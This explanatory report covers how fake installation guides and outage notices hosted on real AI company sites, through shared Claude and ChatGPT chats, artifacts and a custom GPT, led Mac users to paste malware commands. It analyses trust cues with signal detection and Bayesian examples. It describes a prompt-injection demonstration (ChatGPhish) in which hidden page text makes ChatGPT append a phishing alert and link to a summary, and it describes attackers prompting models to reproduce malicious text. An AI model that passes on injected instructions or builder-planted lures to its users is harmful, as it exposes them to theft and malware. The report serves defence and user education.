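# Incidental authenticity cues and user trust in AI-issued instructions

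## What is an incidental authenticity cue, and what is the right amount of trust in an AI's instructions?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often tell people to paste a command, change a setting or take a dose of medicine. An AI-issued instruction is a step that a person is told to take in text that an AI system wrote or appears to have written. Before acting on one, people look at what surrounds it, such as the company logo, the web address, the avatar or a badge. An authenticity cue is any visible feature that a user reads as a sign that a message is genuine or its source reliable. Some cues are diagnostic, meaning that they appear much more often with genuine or safe instructions than with others. A cue is incidental if its presence does not depend on whether this particular instruction is genuine, correct or safe.

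In one case, a Mac user searched Google and clicked the first result, a paid advertisement. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide*, the link led to a tidy step-by-step guide on claude.ai, the real website of the AI company Anthropic, with a badge attributing it to Apple Support. The guide told the user to open Terminal, the Mac's command window, and paste a single command, which installed malware built to steal data and drain cryptocurrency wallets. A stranger, not Anthropic or Apple, had published the guide as a shared conversation, which is a chat that a user makes public at an address on the AI company's website. Security researchers use the name ClickFix for attacks in which a page persuades people to run a harmful command on their own computers. Attackers repeatedly used Anthropic's pages this way in 2026.

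### What the address supports

To get from "this page is on claude.ai" to "I can paste this", a reader has to accept that Anthropic runs the server, that Anthropic wrote the text, that the text is correct, and that the action is safe.

The address is good evidence about the server. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* confirms that the malicious pages sat on claude.ai with a valid certificate, so neither the address nor the certificate would trigger a browser warning. A certificate is a file in which an outside body, a certificate authority, vouches for the link between an encryption key and a domain name. Browsers have traditionally marked it with a padlock, the best-known security indicator (an interface element meant to tell users about security or identity). On a Mozilla mailing list, the security specialist Adam Caudill (2017) wrote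 that the ordinary kind of certificate proves control of a domain, "not who operates it, or if it should be trusted". Users therefore need to know already that claude.ai belongs to Anthropic to identify the server as Anthropic's. Josh Aas (2015), whose organisation runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, argued that such authorities make poor watchdogs for what a site contains.

The domain does not show who wrote the page, because many people can publish there. Anyone on one of Claude's individual plans, including the free one, can publish a snapshot of a chat, and anyone with the link can open it without an account, as Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* explains. OpenAI offers the same kind of link for ChatGPT. The Apple Support badge did not identify the author either. It looked like a provenance signal, which is information for the user about who or what produced a piece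 of content and how it was changed. But *ClaudeFix*, an analysis of a campaign of this kind by the security company Zscaler, concludes that the attackers had probably just set their Claude display name to "Apple Support", which the site then printed on the page.

Even in a private chat, where the company's model composed every word, it is only roughly true that the company wrote the output. The user's requests steer it. Outsiders can also steer it through prompt injection, in which they place text in material the AI system reads and the system treats that text as an instruction.

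An instruction that an AI really wrote can still be wrong. Anthropic has a help entry for users whose Claude produces links that don't work and falsely claims to have sent emails. A correct instruction can also be unsafe, such as a command that erases a disk exactly as described but is run on the wrong disk. Conversely, a stranger's shared conversation may contain good steps. Fyodor Yarochkin, a threat specialist at Trend Micro, draws the general lesson that an instruction needs checking on its own merits, however much the reader trusts the website.

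### Incidental to what?

Liao and Sundar (2022) observe in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* that nobody perceives a model's trustworthiness directly. People see cues, and often process them by rule of thumb ("it has a certificate, so an authority approves"). Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions. The technology's creator must use it truthfully. It must be relevant, meaning it reflects something that makes the model trustworthy: its ability, the good intentions behind it, or the integrity of its process. And it must lead its intended users to well-calibrated judgments, which is a matter of degree.

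They use the term "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues" for cues that sway people despite being irrelevant, such as the surface look of a design or a link to an external website. They accept that some of these cues are unavoidable, because a product has to look like something. They suggest modest remedies: make the cues less prominent while users are still forming a view, remind users that the design came from a template, or steer attention to better evidence. To guard against deception, they favour cues that are expensive to produce, such as a record of audits or certification by an established board. By that standard, the Apple Support badge was a very weak cue, because the attacker needed only a few keystrokes to make it.

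Liao and Sundar's account needs some adjustment before it fits instructions, because it concerns trust in the model and deliberately sets aside trust in the company or brand. On their account, a badge showing that independent auditors have tested a model can be a relevant cue, because it bears on the model's ability. But the same badge appears above every answer the model gives, including the wrong ones, so it helps someone choose between two assistants but doesn't help them tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

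Whether a cue is incidental depends on the question being asked. A domain name is diagnostic of who operates the server but incidental to who wrote the text. Many problems with authenticity cues arise when people treat a sound answer to one question as the answer to another. The usual measure of diagnostic strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a cue appears with genuine messages divided by the rate at which it appears with false ones.

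In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish cue relevance, which is how indicative a cue is of a system's actual trustworthiness, from cue utilization, which is how people interpret and weigh the cue. People may give a cue far more or less weight than its relevance justifies. They list a company's logo among the cues that people may use, and give brand popularity as an example of a less relevant cue. Human likeness may be an even worse cue, because it can raise trust but a designer can give it to any system, regardless of what the system can do.

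### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a source, while reliance is acting on what the source says. Most research on trust in AI takes its definition from the human-factors researchers Lee and See. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Questionnaires can measure this attitude, but reliance has to be observed in behaviour. Only behaviour matters for ClickFix, because the malware runs if the user pastes the command, however doubtful they felt.

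Trust in an AI and compliance with its recommendations are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on trust scales correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. The pattern was the opposite with human experts. Schlicker and colleagues also note that someone who trusts a system may still do a risky task personally, and that someone under time pressure may comply without trusting the system.

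Trust in an AI's instructions should be calibrated, rising and falling with how reliable the source is in the case at hand. The matching behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting bad advice and under-reliance is rejecting good advice, so neither trust nor reliance should be maximised. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, points out that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment. Good judgment depends on whether trust changes with the evidence and whether the action fits the risk. Heavy use does not show that a system deserves trust either, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also warns against confusing the two.

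Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found only 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics and met their other criteria. They coded attempts to improve it as having a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

### Measuring calibration

Liao and Sundar recommend testing a cue by changing the quality of the thing it is supposed to reflect and checking whether users' trust changes to match. A more behavioural test measures how often people follow good instructions and how often they follow bad ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats the first as a hit rate, H, and the second as a false-alarm rate, F, using signal detection theory, a standard tool from the psychology of perception.

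The theory assumes that each instruction leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is. Good instructions make a better impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The user follows whatever lands above some threshold. Two quantities then describe the user:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the user cannot tell good instructions from bad ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the user is generally willing to comply, whatever the quality of the instruction.

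An example shows why it helps to distinguish them. Suppose researchers give people a mix of good and bad instructions, first on a plain page and then on one with a familiar logo.

| Invented data | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Good instructions followed | 90% | 96% |
| Bad instructions followed | 70% | 85% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Criterion, c | −0.90 | −1.39 |

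The logo has made people more likely to follow instructions but no better at telling good ones from bad. If 5% of the instructions are bad, the share of right decisions (good instructions followed plus bad ones refused) still rises with the logo, from 87% to about 92%, so a study that reported only accuracy would count the logo as a success. Out of 2,000 instructions, people follow 114 more good ones and 15 more bad ones. The logo therefore does net harm if following a bad instruction does more than 7.6 times as much harm as following a good one does good. A command that empties a wallet would easily exceed that threshold.

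Benk and Miller (2026) found a similar pattern in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some unaided and some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI gave a recommendation, the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the unaided group, with the largest drop when the recommendation came with an explanation. The type of help had no significant overall effect on discrimination or accuracy. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criterion was no more stable. The parallel is imperfect because a "hit" in this study meant spotting a theme that was there, whether or not the advice was good, and people were influenced by a recommendation rather than a logo.

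In practice, though, people sometimes lean towards rejecting an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The formulas above give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63 for those rates, which means people again discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice, but were biased towards rejecting it. This may be because they had already formed an opinion, whereas someone looking up how to install a program usually has none.

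What, then, is the right amount of trust? For a given d′ there is a best threshold, and it depends on how common bad instructions are and what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the sister task of catching errors in AI-assisted work, and defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. For instructions, the rule is to follow one only if the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a good instruction as from a bad one, where

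β = (share bad ÷ share good) × (loss from following a bad one ÷ gain from following a good one)

and the matching criterion is c = ln β ÷ d′.

Suppose again that 5% of instructions are bad and that the invented user has a d′ of 0.76. If the loss from a bad instruction equals the gain from a good one, the best policy is to follow practically everything. If the loss is 19 times the gain, c should be zero, and the user follows about 65% of the good instructions and 35% of the bad. If it is 200 times the gain, the user should follow fewer than one good instruction in a hundred, which is effectively refusing them all. Yarochkin's practical advice is similar. He recommends treating any request to paste a terminal command as a red flag, whatever the domain, and installing tools through official package managers instead.

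Refusing every instruction is this user's best policy only because the user is so poor at telling good instructions from bad ones. If d′ were 3, with the same 5% of bad instructions and the same 200-fold loss, the best threshold would let through about 76% of the good instructions and 1% of the bad.

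## How have real AI company pages been used to deliver harmful instructions?

The Claude guide credited to Apple Support was part of a series of attacks that began by December 2025 and was still going in September 2026. The attackers used features that let any user publish on the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, without breaking into the companies' systems. They then drew people to the pages, mostly through paid search results. Criminals had earlier done much the same with Dropbox, Google Docs and GitHub.

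### Shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations

*Infostealer has entered the chat* (Kaspersky, 2025) describes an attack on people searching Google for Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser for the Mac. The first sponsored result offered the download and linked visibly to chatgpt.com. It opened a short, tidy installation guide with instructions to copy one line into Terminal, run it and grant any permissions it requested. The line installed both AMOS, malware that steals passwords, documents and cryptocurrency wallets, and a backdoor for controlling the Mac remotely.

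This was a real ChatGPT page, delivered by OpenAI's servers, with a guide written by OpenAI's model. According to Kaspersky, the attackers prompted the model until it produced the text they wanted, then removed the earlier part of the dialogue. Users could therefore tell from the address that OpenAI hosted the page, and from the layout that someone had talked to ChatGPT, but not who had asked for the guide or why. Kaspersky adds that when a user pastes the instructions into a new chat and asks whether to follow them, ChatGPT answers that doing so isn't safe.

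The page displayed the line "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous" above the chat. Readers need some familiarity with the sharing feature to understand from this line that OpenAI had not published the guide. The line also can't help anyone tell a malicious anonymous chat from a useful one, because it appears on both.

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infection the security company investigated on 5 December 2025. A Mac user searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS" and found two AI conversations near the top of the results, one on chatgpt.com and one on grok.com, the site of xAI's chatbot Grok. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, which had numbered steps, neatly formatted commands and assurances that the clean-up would not affect personal data. The command installed AMOS here too. The Grok conversation gave nearly the same instructions,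 and Huntress found the poisoned results again when it reworded the question.

Huntress lists what it thinks the user trusted: the search engine, the website, the chat format, the content, and the everyday habit of pasting commands. The content is at least evidence about the instruction itself, but its key part was an encoded string that few readers could check by eye. Huntress also says there were "no red flags", which slightly overstates the case, since the script displayed a prompt for the Mac's password that didn't look like Apple's.

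It is less clear how the links reached the top of the page. Huntress attributes their position to manipulation of the search rankings. But *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025), by the independent Mac writer at The Eclectic Light Company, repeated the search and found the ChatGPT link at the top of Google's sponsored results. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* also describes a sponsored result. If the links were sponsored, their position showed only that somebody had paid for it.

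Kaspersky and Huntress also disagree about whether to call the technique ClickFix. Kaspersky calls it a variant of ClickFix, while Huntress says its case was not ClickFix, apparently because it lacked the usual fake "prove you're human" check. Both cases fit the broader definition, which doesn't require such a check.

### Public Claude artifacts

Claude can make documents, charts and small web pages, called artifacts, which users can publish at a claude.ai address. Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix* reports that in February 2026 researchers at the software company MacPaw found an artifact titled "macOS Secure Command Execution". It contained instructions to paste a command that installed MacSync, another data stealer. People reached it through sponsored results for technical searches such as "online DNS resolver" and "HomeBrew".

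The attackers had hijacked the verified Google Ads accounts of a Canadian children's charity, Earth Rangers, and a Colombian watch retailer, and the ads passed Google's checks. Google had in effect relied on an incidental cue of its own, because verification established who owned an account without confirming who was buying ads with it at the time.

AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* describes a malicious artifact that followed the official installation instructions for Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on a Mac, but replaced the command. The genuine site also asks users to paste a command, so the request matched what readers expected and was no warning sign. The standard advice to install software through an official package manager would not have helped them much either, since Homebrew is the package manager they were trying to install.

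Artifacts were used again in July, when people searching Bing for Claude's desktop app landed on a claude.ai page that imitated Anthropic's download page, according to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*. The download button led to an outside address and to SectopRAT, a remote access trojan (malware that gives an attacker control of the computer). There was no command to paste, so this was not strictly ClickFix, but the page still used the real claude.ai address to make a harmful instruction look legitimate.

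According to Huntress, Anthropic does not vet public artifacts and labels every one "Content is user-generated and unverified." The notice is accurate, but because it appears on every artifact, it does not help users tell harmful artifacts from harmless ones. It is much more useful for telling an artifact from a page that Anthropic wrote, and the attackers were counting on users to confuse the two. Huntress does not report how many victims noticed the label.

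### Claude chats signed "Apple Support"

Sponsored results for searches such as "Claude Mac download" led people to malicious shared Claude chats that posed as official guides to installing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at Trendyol Group, drew attention to the chats in a LinkedIn post on 10 May 2026. The news site BleepingComputer independently found a second malicious chat, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026).

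A shared Claude chat's web address shows which site hosts it, but not who wrote the instructions, and the account name can be false. For *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026), the Mac security company Moonlock opened a Claude account called "Apple Support" with only an email address and no identity check. It then had Claude reproduce the attackers' instructions and shared the chat. Claude added a scam warning at the end, but the platform published the link anyway. The criminals' own chats had no such warning, and Moonlock thinks the criminals had got Claude to repeat prepared text word for word.

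These pages were more misleading about authorship than the ChatGPT page in Kaspersky's case, where the word "anonymous" at least showed that the author was unknown. Trend Micro saw chats signed "Corda Team" and "Apple Support", and notes that the pages carried a disclaimer.

Trend Micro tracked one such operation from 8 April to 14 June. It started on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service, at addresses resembling the names of Claude, ChatGPT's coding tool Codex and other developer software. On 6 May the operators began advertising shared Claude chats instead, and from 21 May all the activity Trend Micro observed was on claude.ai. The operators mostly targeted people looking for programming tools, who are used to running commands they find on a web page.

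### A false outage and a false model

Other attackers used a page on ChatGPT's own website to tell people that ChatGPT was unavailable. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a report for the browser-security company Push Security, describes a chatgpt.com page that had a professional-looking notice and no conversation. People reached it through search ads after typing "chatgpt", "chatgpt free" or a misspelling such as "chatgo". The notice said that traffic was high, the website was down, and they should download the desktop app to continue. Its button led to a close copy of OpenAI's download page, hosted at an unrelated address, that supplied malware.

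The attackers had designed the notice as a small web page and used a ChatGPT feature to display it at a public link. The address again correctly identified OpenAI as the host. The page named no author, but two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", were a clue that it was fake, because an outage notice would not need them. Users could also have detected the deception by checking the address again after clicking through to the download page, because OpenAI's real download page is on chatgpt.com. Maharaj found that the download site showed automated scanners a different page, for a company working in virtual reality.

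In September the false outage notice came from a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with particular instructions and can share with others. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) reports that sponsored Google results for "chatgpt" led to a custom GPT named "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an OpenAI model. It gave practically the same reply whatever people typed, according to *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* (Keverenge, 2026). *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) gives the reply's title as "Service Availability Notice". The reply said that the main domain had limited availability and linked to a "backup domain".

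The backup was a page on Google Sites, Google's free website builder, that imitated the test the internet company Cloudflare uses to check that visitors are human. It told visitors to paste a command into their computer, and the command installed a remote access trojan.

More of the cues were real here than in any of the other attacks. The address belonged to OpenAI, the chat was live, and ChatGPT was replying to the user's own message. Users who thought the instructions came from ChatGPT itself were right, but ChatGPT was following instructions from whoever had built the GPT. Zorz, Keverenge and Palmer don't mention anything on the page that would have shown users who that was.

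Zorz advises that no legitimate website will ever ask people to paste something into Terminal or a command prompt. This is too broad, since Homebrew's official instructions ask users to do exactly that. Palmer quotes a narrower rule from the researchers that is safer to rely on: no legitimate site asks anyone to paste a command to prove that they are human.

### ChatGPhish and the chat window

In all the cases so far, the victim had to open something that a stranger had published. *ChatGPhish*, published by the identity-security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes a demonstration in which users stay in their own chat. Using prompt injection, Permiso hid instructions in a web page, opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT gave an accurate summary, followed in the same reply by an alert that a new device had been added to the user's account, with a link to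 click.

The borrowed authenticity cue is the chat window, which correctly indicated that ChatGPT produced the reply. Users generally assume that the contents of a reply also come from the assistant, but here the alert and the link came from whoever wrote the web page. ChatGPT showed the link as a normal clickable part of its answer, without labeling its source. The good summary just above the alert may have made it more believable, though Permiso did not test that on anyone.

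In another version, the reply contained a QR code instead of a link. The user would scan it with a phone, so the computer's browser would never show the destination or check it against a list of dangerous sites. The trick worked on Permiso's own page as well as on GitHub, so the problem was not limited to one website. Permiso says Firefox was not at fault either, since it only sent the page's text to ChatGPT.

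Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the behaviour from the details given. Permiso's fuller report on 1 May was first marked "Not Applicable", and OpenAI's disclosure programme later marked it as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported. Two days after the findings were published, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reported no sign of a fix.

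Nobody has confirmed that criminals have used the method. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), the news site The Register reproduced it on the day of publication, so it worked on the live product outside Permiso's own tests. The only attack eWeek describes is Permiso's simulation, although it writes of a "campaign" by "threat actors".

### Visits, incidents and infections

News coverage of these attacks often gives large numbers, most of which are counts of visits.

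| Case | Visits | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Disk-space chats, December 2025 (Huntress) | No figure | One infected Mac |
| Claude artifact, February 2026 (Hackread) | Over 15,600 views | No figure |
| Two Claude artifacts (AdGuard) | About 25,000 clicks | No figure |
| GitLab pages and Claude chats, April to June 2026 (Trend Micro) | 2,530 traffic hits, of which 626 on claude.ai | No figure |
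| Claude artifact, July 2026 (Huntress) | No figure | More than 29 organisations hit |
| "Plus 5.6", September 2026 (Zorz) | No figure | At least 40 incidents, two of them traced to the custom GPT |

Trend Micro leads its report with 106 malicious hostnames and "over 2,000 victims" whom the operators directed to malicious pages. It counts traffic hits as victims and does not say how many of them ran the command. The total covers the whole operation, and only about a quarter of the hits were on claude.ai. Of the 106 hostnames, 92 were on GitLab Pages. The most visited Claude chat in the May wave had 55 hits.

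The figures for artifacts come from counters on the pages, which can include repeat visits, researchers, and people who read the page and left. Hackread and AdGuard both describe pages aimed at people looking for Homebrew, so their counts may overlap and shouldn't be added together.

All 40 "Plus 5.6" incidents involved the same Google Sites page, but people could reach that page without using the custom GPT. The researchers could confirm that the victim had come through the custom GPT in only two incidents. Palmer writes of at least 40 infections related to the campaign, which is accurate only if every incident was an infection, and doesn't show that the custom GPT caused all 40.

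### What the companies did

Google told IT Brew in December 2025 that it had suspended the advertising accounts behind the disk-space chats and was monitoring for further abuse. New ads leading to malicious pages on real AI company domains appeared on Google in February, May, June and September 2026. Trend Micro counted 33 new Google ad campaigns in the September wave.

Anthropic banned the accounts that Trend Micro reported, disabled the shared chats and said it was adding further protections to the sharing feature. It had also removed the July artifact by 22 July, but the outside address that the artifact used stayed active, and Huntress saw more incidents from it through August.

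OpenAI did not answer IT Brew's questions in December. xAI's whole reply to IT Brew was "Legacy Media Lies." Shared ChatGPT chats were again spreading AMOS malware in August 2026, this time through a fake Codex download. OpenAI removed the GPT "Plus 5.6" by 25 September, and Keverenge reports that researchers found another GPT from the same campaign two days later. When Zorz checked on 29 September, the second GPT was still online but no longer sent people to the fake Cloudflare page.

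Most of these measures came after somebody had reported a particular page, and according to "Plus 5.6," a page can draw many people in the hours or days before it comes down. Trend Micro wants Anthropic to look for shared chats that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from paid ads, and wants Google to check ads that link to such chats more strictly. Jonathan Semon, who worked on the December case at Huntress, suggested a notice on shared chats telling readers not to run commands from them, though people may not heed such notices. Malwarebytes says that Apple's macOS 26.4 and later versions warn users of possible ClickFix attacks on the computer itself.

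### Did the cues make people comply?

Some people followed instructions on pages that carried authenticity cues, but this doesn't show that they complied because of the cues. Huntress writes that its December victim believed the advice came from a trusted AI assistant, but gives no interview or other source for this. The victim also had a full disk, found the link at the top of the search results and saw a plausible set of steps. Any of these might have been enough to persuade them, even on a page with an unfamiliar address.

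The reports also cover only computers on which somebody ran the command. They leave out people who read "anonymous", grew suspicious and closed the page, because there was no incident to investigate. Measuring the effect of the address would require comparing the share of visitors who followed the same guide on claude.ai and on an unknown domain.

Trend Micro's data comes closest to a comparison of the two kinds of address, because the same operators used both. Their pages received about 68 hits a day in the four weeks before they turned to claude.ai, and the Claude chats received about 18 a day over the two later waves. The real address therefore did not bring in more visitors, although ad spending may have changed and some chats may have been removed quickly. The data does not measure whether the real address persuaded a larger share of visitors.

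The operators evidently thought the move worthwhile, since they gave up GitLab altogether. They may have wanted to get past filters rather than win readers' trust. Security software and browser filters treat claude.ai as safe, so a page there can reach more people even if nobody looks at the address bar. Both Trend Micro and Maharaj stress this advantage.

Attackers can also target people without using an AI company's real pages. In one example, Microsoft describes an attack on 13 March 2026 that targeted over 66,000 devices with a made-up product, the "Awesome AI Windows Plugin", and probably reached people through free film-streaming sites. The number of devices is far higher than any figure in the table, but the audience was so different that we can learn little from the comparison about what a real address adds.

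Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Moonlock's article offers a free trial of its app, and Push Security tells readers that its customers are already safe. This commercial interest matters more for the companies' explanations of why people complied, which none of them tested, than for their accounts of what was on the pages. Others could check the pages and sometimes did, as The Eclectic Light Company did with the ChatGPT link.

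## Is it reasonable to judge an instruction by a logo or a web address?

People who trusted a guide because it was on claude.ai were not necessarily careless. An address is good evidence as long as genuine guides have it far more often than false ones do, and relying on it saves the effort of checking the instruction itself. But the address becomes much weaker evidence if the company lets strangers publish on its website, even if the pages look the same as before.

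### What an address is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a cue should change someone's mind. In its odds form, the rule is

odds that a guide is genuine, given the cue = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

In an invented set of 1,000 installation guides, 800 are genuine and 200 are false, so the odds that a guide is genuine are 4 to 1 before a reader checks the domain. For simplicity, this example treats the genuine guides as safe and the false ones as harmful. At first, strangers can hardly ever publish on the company's real domain, which appears on 95% of the genuine guides and 5% of the false ones. Then the company opens the domain to the public, and the share of false guides that carry it rises to 60%.

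| Invented data | Domain closed to strangers | Domain open to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine guides on the domain | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| False guides on the domain | 10 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Likelihood ratio | 19 | 1.58 |
| Odds that a guide there is genuine | 76 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Share of guides there that are genuine | 98.7% | 86.4% |

A user who still trusts the domain out of habit expects about 1 in 77 of its guides to be false, but about 1 in 7 now are. Users are slow to unlearn this habit from experience because most of the guides still work.

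Whether the habit is still worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a false guide does 20 times as much harm as a genuine one does good, following every guide on a domain benefits the user only when the odds that a guide is genuine are better than 20 to 1. The odds are 76 to 1 on the closed domain, which is high enough, but only 6.3 to 1 on the open one.

Once the domain is open, the user can still reject a guide for having an unfamiliar address, but can no longer accept one just for having the right address. Of the guides at other addresses, 40 are genuine and 80 are false, so each has a one-in-three chance of being genuine, compared with four in five for guides in general.

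Cues that always appear together should count only once. Every shared Claude chat has Anthropic's domain, a valid certificate and Claude's usual layout, so a reader who has taken the domain into account learns nothing more from the other two. Someone who treated the domain and the layout as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, would put the odds at 1,444 to 1. The correct odds would be 76 to 1, or 6.3 to 1 on the open domain.

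The reports on the attacks don't yet provide enough data to do this calculation for claude.ai or chatgpt.com. The security companies counted malicious pages and their visitors, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how many genuine guides are on those domains. The prior odds also vary, and are probably worse for someone who arrives through a paid search result than for someone who follows a link from the software's own documentation.

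### Why a cue has to cost impostors more

The address in the example lost its value once impostors could get it for free. The economist Michael Spence worked out the general condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines how employers judge applicants by their education. A signal can separate good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones can get it with less money or effort.

In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and education doesn't change this. Getting y units of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones only y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who got 1.5 units would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without any education. A more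 productive applicant would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive applicants therefore get the education, which confirms the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive.

If education cost everyone y/2, both groups would get it and the employer could no longer tell them apart. The sharing feature had much the same effect on claude.ai, because an impostor no longer had to break into the site to post instructions there.

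Making a cue expensive doesn't solve the problem if honest and dishonest people pay the same price. Both groups in Spence's example gain equally from looking educated, but a thief who empties cryptocurrency wallets may earn far more from a convincing page than an honest author does. The cue deters the thief only if it costs more than the deception brings in. Liao and Sundar, who favour expensive cues, concede that the expense can exclude smaller businesses. A flat fee, such as the price of a paid account badge, could deter those businesses but be trivial to a successful criminal.

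The employer in Spence's model also learns from experience, because each recruit's productivity eventually becomes clear. People who follow AI instructions get worse feedback. Someone who loses money weeks after pasting a command may never connect the loss to the command, and so may keep trusting the same cue.

### The padlock on phishing sites

The browser padlock went through this change over about a decade. It marked sites that used HTTPS, an encrypted connection that requires the site to have a certificate. In 2009, Herley wrote in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that certificates were "almost unknown" on reported phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords and other data.

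The security company PhishLabs later tracked the share of phishing sites that used HTTPS for the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. The share rose from under 5% at the end of 2016 to nearly a third a year later, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2017* (2018). It reached 49% by the third quarter of 2018, as the news site Krebs on Security (2018) reported, and 84% by the end of 2020, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2020* (2021). It then levelled off at about 83% in early 2021.

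Genuine sites were adopting HTTPS too, but they had started from a much higher level. HTTPS accounted for 45% of the sites that Firefox users loaded at the end of 2016 and two-thirds a year later. If those figures are representative of genuine sites, a genuine site went from being more than 9 times as likely as a fake one to show the padlock to about twice as likely.

APWG's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records* reports that by the end of 2020, HTTPS was more common on phishing sites than on websites in general, 66.8% of which had it. Websites in general were about 0.8 times as likely as phishing sites to have a padlock, which would make the padlock slight evidence against a site. But many websites never ask for a password, and phishing sites mostly imitate ones that do, so genuine login pages are a better comparison. If practically all of those had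 a padlock by then, they were about 1.2 times as likely as phishing sites to have one. The padlock therefore gave almost no reassurance, though a login page without one was very suspicious.

Spence's condition fits this history well. Of the certificates that PhishLabs found on phishing sites in late 2020, 89% were the ordinary domain-control kind, which authorities commonly issue for free. Phishers rarely had "extended validation" certificates, for which an authority also checks the organisation's legal identity. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) counts only 11 phishing sites with one, all of them legitimate sites that attackers had hacked.

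Many phishers got their padlocks on purpose. Some phishing pages had a certificate only because the attackers had broken into a site that already used HTTPS. But for two of the most imitated brands, nearly three-quarters of the HTTPS phishing sites were on domains that the phishers had registered themselves. A phishing page works without a certificate, and APWG infers that these phishers expected the padlock to make their pages more convincing. In an informal PhishLabs poll from November 2017, over 80% of respondents thought the green padlock meant that a site was legitimate, safe or both. The poll supports the phishers' reasoning but doesn't measure how many more people they deceived by using the padlock.

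### Seals that attracted the wrong sites

A cue can also become worse than useless. In the 2000s many commercial websites displayed a "trust seal", a badge from an organisation that certified their practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the members of two seal schemes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with about half a million popular websites.

To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from each site on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

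| | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it | Likelihood ratio of the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) | 2.4 |

Edelman doesn't report likelihood ratios, but they can be calculated from his counts. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 among all these sites and 17.5 to 1 among those with the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less if it had the seal. The pattern held when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

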